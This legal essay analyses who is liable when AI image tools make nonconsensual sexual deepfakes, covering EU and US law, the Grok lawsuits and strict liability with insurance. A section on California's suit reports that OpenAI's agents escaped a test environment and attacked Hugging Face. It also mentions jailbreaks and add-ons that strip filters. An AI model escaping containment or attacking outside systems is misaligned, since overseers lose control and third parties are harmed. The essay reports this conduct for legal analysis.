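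If a business builds a hobbyist's free add-on into a paid app, the business is liable for defects in the add-on and the hobbyist is not. Likewise, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, regards product liability as one of the main legal incentives for businesses that deploy modified models, but points out that it does little about non-commercial misuse. Much of the distribution of add-ons is non-commercial, so compensation law has the same gap for free add-ons as the EU ban.

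### Claims based on the ban or on data protection law

National law may let a victim sue because a company broke the ban. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for breaking a law that is meant to protect others. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving vehicles protect individual car buyers as well as the public, so national law had to give buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software a right to compensation from the manufacturer. The argument that the ban protects individuals seems at least as strong, because recital 11 mentions protecting women, children and other individuals.

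A German court would probably allow a claim under section 823(2), though none has yet had time to decide one. A provider could argue that lawmakers chose public enforcement and deliberately created no right to damages, but section 823(2) is an existing national remedy, and recital 16 does not affect such remedies. In countries without a similar rule, a breach of the ban could still be evidence that the provider was at fault. These claims may not require a diagnosis, so they matter to the second woman in the example above.

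The person harmed may also have a claim under data protection law. A realistic fake of an identifiable person is personal data, and Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must prove some damage, but that it need not be serious. A user who keeps the picture at home may fall under the exemption for personal activities. A provider might argue that it only processed the photograph on the user's behalf, but this argument is weak if the provider decided how the system would treat photographs of people or kept the pictures to train its next model.

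### Negligence and design defects in the United States

American victims mostly rely on state law. A negligence claim depends on whether the provider took reasonable care against foreseeable misuse. In a design-defect claim, the victim typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For the unfiltered editor, the alternative is the same editor with a filter, which competitors already sell. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer may instead have to prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks once the victim shows that the design caused the injury.

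Courts have not resolved whether an AI service is a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue design claims against Character.AI over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties later settled.

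Many states also restrict compensation for emotional distress that a careless defendant caused without physically injuring or endangering anyone. They allow it much more readily when the defendant acted intentionally, so a claim for distress is easier to win against the user than against the provider.

A provider may also defend itself by showing that someone altered its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for an alteration that disabled a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. Under that rule, the developer of the open-weight image model would have a strong defence against claims over the undressing add-on.

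The defence has limits. The same court later allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed it for use without the guard. A victim could make the same argument about an image program whose filter has an "off" switch. In California, an alteration generally excuses the manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. A jailbreak does not change the product itself, so a provider can't easily call it an alteration in any state.

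### Section 230 and the output of a company's own model

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This is why a victim usually can't sue a social network for a picture that a user posted. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

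An AI company can argue that the user created the image, because the user chose the victim, uploaded her photograph and asked the model to remove her clothes. On this view, the model is a neutral tool, like a word processor that someone uses to write a threat. A ruling against the company might also put at risk ordinary services that use AI to summarise or translate what their users write.

The victim can answer that the company's model made the unlawful part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The user of an image editor supplies a picture of a clothed woman, and the model generates the naked body. A word processor used to write a threat adds nothing comparable. The victim can also base her claim on the image editor's design. In 2021, the same court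 let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court reasoned that the claim did not treat Snap as a publisher.

The victim's reading fits the wording of Section 230 better, and the law's two main drafters have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that material an AI generates would fall outside the protection, but the Court has not decided the point. A site that only hosts the undressing add-on has a much better claim to protection, since someone else made the file.

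### The suits over Grok

Several cases may test these arguments. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexual images that Grok had made of her. She argued that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed and a public nuisance. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring any case there.

The place of trial is also disputed in a proposed class action, in which a few women want to sue on behalf of many. In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A class action can help victims because one person's damages may not cover the cost of fighting a large company. But a court must find that the claims have enough in common, and xAI can argue that the pictures, prompts and injuries all differ.

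Suing can also expose victims to the attention they want to escape. In July, a judge in California allowed women suing xAI over Grok deepfakes to keep their names secret, finding that they reasonably feared threats and retaliation (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

A further proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, makes the more serious allegation that xAI knowingly let Grok make nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then used them to train Grok. If that were proved, xAI could hardly describe Grok as a neutral tool that users had abused.

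In the most recent individual suit, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint. She had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She says that X users asked Grok for sexual images of her and that Grok posted them in reply, including some in lingerie and one without her hijab. When she reported the images in early January, X allegedly hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

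None of this is proven. If Grok's own account published the pictures, it is harder for the companies to argue that they are another person's content. If X hid reported pictures only from the person who complained, she can argue that the companies knew about the harm and let it continue. Civil claims like hers can also cover pictures outside the EU ban's definition of intimate material.

xAI has tried to direct responsibility towards users. In July, it sued a user over CSAM made with Grok while facing lawsuits over such material itself, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out. A user's guilt doesn't clear the provider if its own carelessness also contributed, though in many states a jury can divide the damages between them.

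Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's AI companies in November, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that the companies broke its trade practices law by supplying Grok without good enough protections. This claim doesn't depend on anything the companies promised, and it resembles the EU's second tier. Neither court has ruled yet.

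### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, applies similar ideas to a different kind of harm. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models.

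OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument may not help much in court, because a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it.

The harm in this case came from OpenAI's own agents. No outside user gave them criminal instructions, so OpenAI can't blame one, as the provider of an image editor can. A win for California would support the argument that AI companies must foresee what their systems may do, but it would not establish that they are liable for their customers' actions.

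The suit would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses either. California is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, surrender of profits, restitution of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is one of two federal bills that would make private claims easier. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes emotional distress and damage to reputation, which would remove one of the main obstacles in state law. A business that deployed a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused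 it.

The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, covers people who make or share sexual deepfakes. Victims could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or more if the deepfake was connected with stalking or sexual assault. The Act would not give victims a similar claim against a merely careless provider.

### One victim and three defendants

Suppose a company starts selling a photo-editing program in Europe and the United States in 2027. A small firm combines it with an add-on that digitally undresses people in photos and sells the result as an app. A man uses the app to make a fake nude of a teacher he works with and sends it to their colleagues. The teacher develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses. She spends €5,000 on therapy and loses €15,000 in earnings.

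| Defendant | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the program (provider) | Liable if the program was already defective without the add-on | Depends on the state's rule on alterations |
| The firm that sells the app (modifier) | Liable as a manufacturer | Probably liable, though it may invoke Section 230 |
| The man who made the picture (user) | Liable under national law | Liable under state law |

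The man is the easiest to hold responsible, because he acted deliberately and his identity is known. The teacher can claim for humiliation as well as illness under the privacy laws of most European countries, and for intentional infliction of emotional distress in the United States. Some states, including California, also have specific laws on sexual deepfakes. But the man may not have €20,000, and home insurance rarely covers deliberate wrongs.

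In the EU, the firm counts as the app's manufacturer. It also breached the first tier of the ban, which helps the teacher show that the app was defective. In the United States, advertising the app for undressing people would undermine any claim that it was a neutral tool. Collecting the money is difficult in both places because small sellers of such apps can close down or move abroad within days.

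The company has the most money and the best defence. In the EU, it avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably appeared after it supplied the program and outside its control. The company does not consent to add-ons merely by making it technically possible to install them. If the program already undressed people when plainly asked, the company and the firm may both be liable for the full €20,000. The teacher can then collect the full amount from the company, which can try to recover a share from the firm.

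In New York, the company would rely on the moulding machine case. In California, it would have to argue that nobody could reasonably have expected such an add-on, which is hardly credible because model-sharing sites host many of them.

Two changes to the facts would make the teacher's position much worse. Without a diagnosis, she would lose her product liability claims in the EU, and her American negligence claims would be doubtful. If a hobbyist had given the add-on away and the man had installed it himself, the only business left for her to sue would be the company, which has a strong defence. She might sue the hobbyist for knowingly helping the man, but she would first have to identify the hobbyist.

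### Strict liability with insurance

Recital 2 of the EU directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. In practice, the person harmed must still prove a defect, so a court has to decide whether the editor's filters were good enough, which involves much of the same argument as deciding fault. If the filters were good enough, the people in the few pictures that got past them receive nothing from the provider.

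Strict liability would make providers pay for every prohibited picture their systems produced, however good their safeguards. In the earlier example, a provider could reasonably skip a €4 million layer of checks that would have prevented 40 fake nudes, each causing €10,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, the 40 people depicted bear the loss. Under strict liability, the provider pays them €400,000. If it has two million customers, that is 20 cents each, so the people who benefit from the editor would pay for the harm it causes.

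The provider still wouldn't buy the extra layer, because paying compensation is cheaper. Economists have understood since Steven Shavell's 1980 work that strict liability gives a company roughly the same reason to take precautions as a well-applied negligence rule. Under strict liability, the company also pays for the harm that remains, so it has a reason to drop a function that isn't worth its full cost. It may also look for cheap precautions that no court would have thought to require.

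Strict liability could also help where nobody seems to be at fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses the "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for harm that a machine causes in ways its manufacturer can't foresee, and proposes some strict criminal liability for users and developers. Strict liability is easier to justify in compensation law, because nobody is convicted of a crime. With fake nudes, however, the gap usually arises because the victim can't find the guilty user or the user can't pay.

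The law could require providers of image editors to carry insurance, as it does for drivers, so that a victim gets paid even if a small company goes bankrupt. Insurers might require providers to test their filters and charge careless ones more. A fund paid for by a levy on providers could help victims who never learn which system made a picture, much as funds in EU countries compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Article 8 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people harmed by a defective product who can't recover from anyone liable.

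One objection is that insurers may not want the business. They have few past claims to use in setting prices, and one popular jailbreak could produce thousands of victims in a week. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has already published optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers also normally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the owner of a nudifying app might be unable to buy cover. That would be good if it kept the app off the market, but not if the owner operated without insurance. The EU's review of the availability of product liability insurance, required by December 2030, should show whether this objection is justified.

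Critics can also object that it is unfair to make a careful company pay for a stranger's crime. Car insurance covers a driver's own mistakes, whereas here the user meant to cause the harm. The provider could in theory recover the money from the user, but often can't in practice. This objection has some merit, but if the provider doesn't pay, the victim bears the loss, and she contributed even less to the picture than the provider did.

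The practical risks are harder to dismiss. Fixed payments without proof of injury could attract fraud, because someone could generate fake nudes of themselves through a friend's account and claim compensation. Providers might also block more lawful pictures, since each prohibited one they missed would cost them money. Developers of open-weight models can't count how often people misuse their models or charge users for the risk, so compulsory insurance could end free releases.

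Strict liability makes the most sense for companies that run image editors on their own servers and earn money from them. They can keep records that help expose false claims, and they can spread the cost over their customers. For open-weight models, it is fairer to hold developers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions before release, with a compensation fund for victims who can't recover damages from anyone else.
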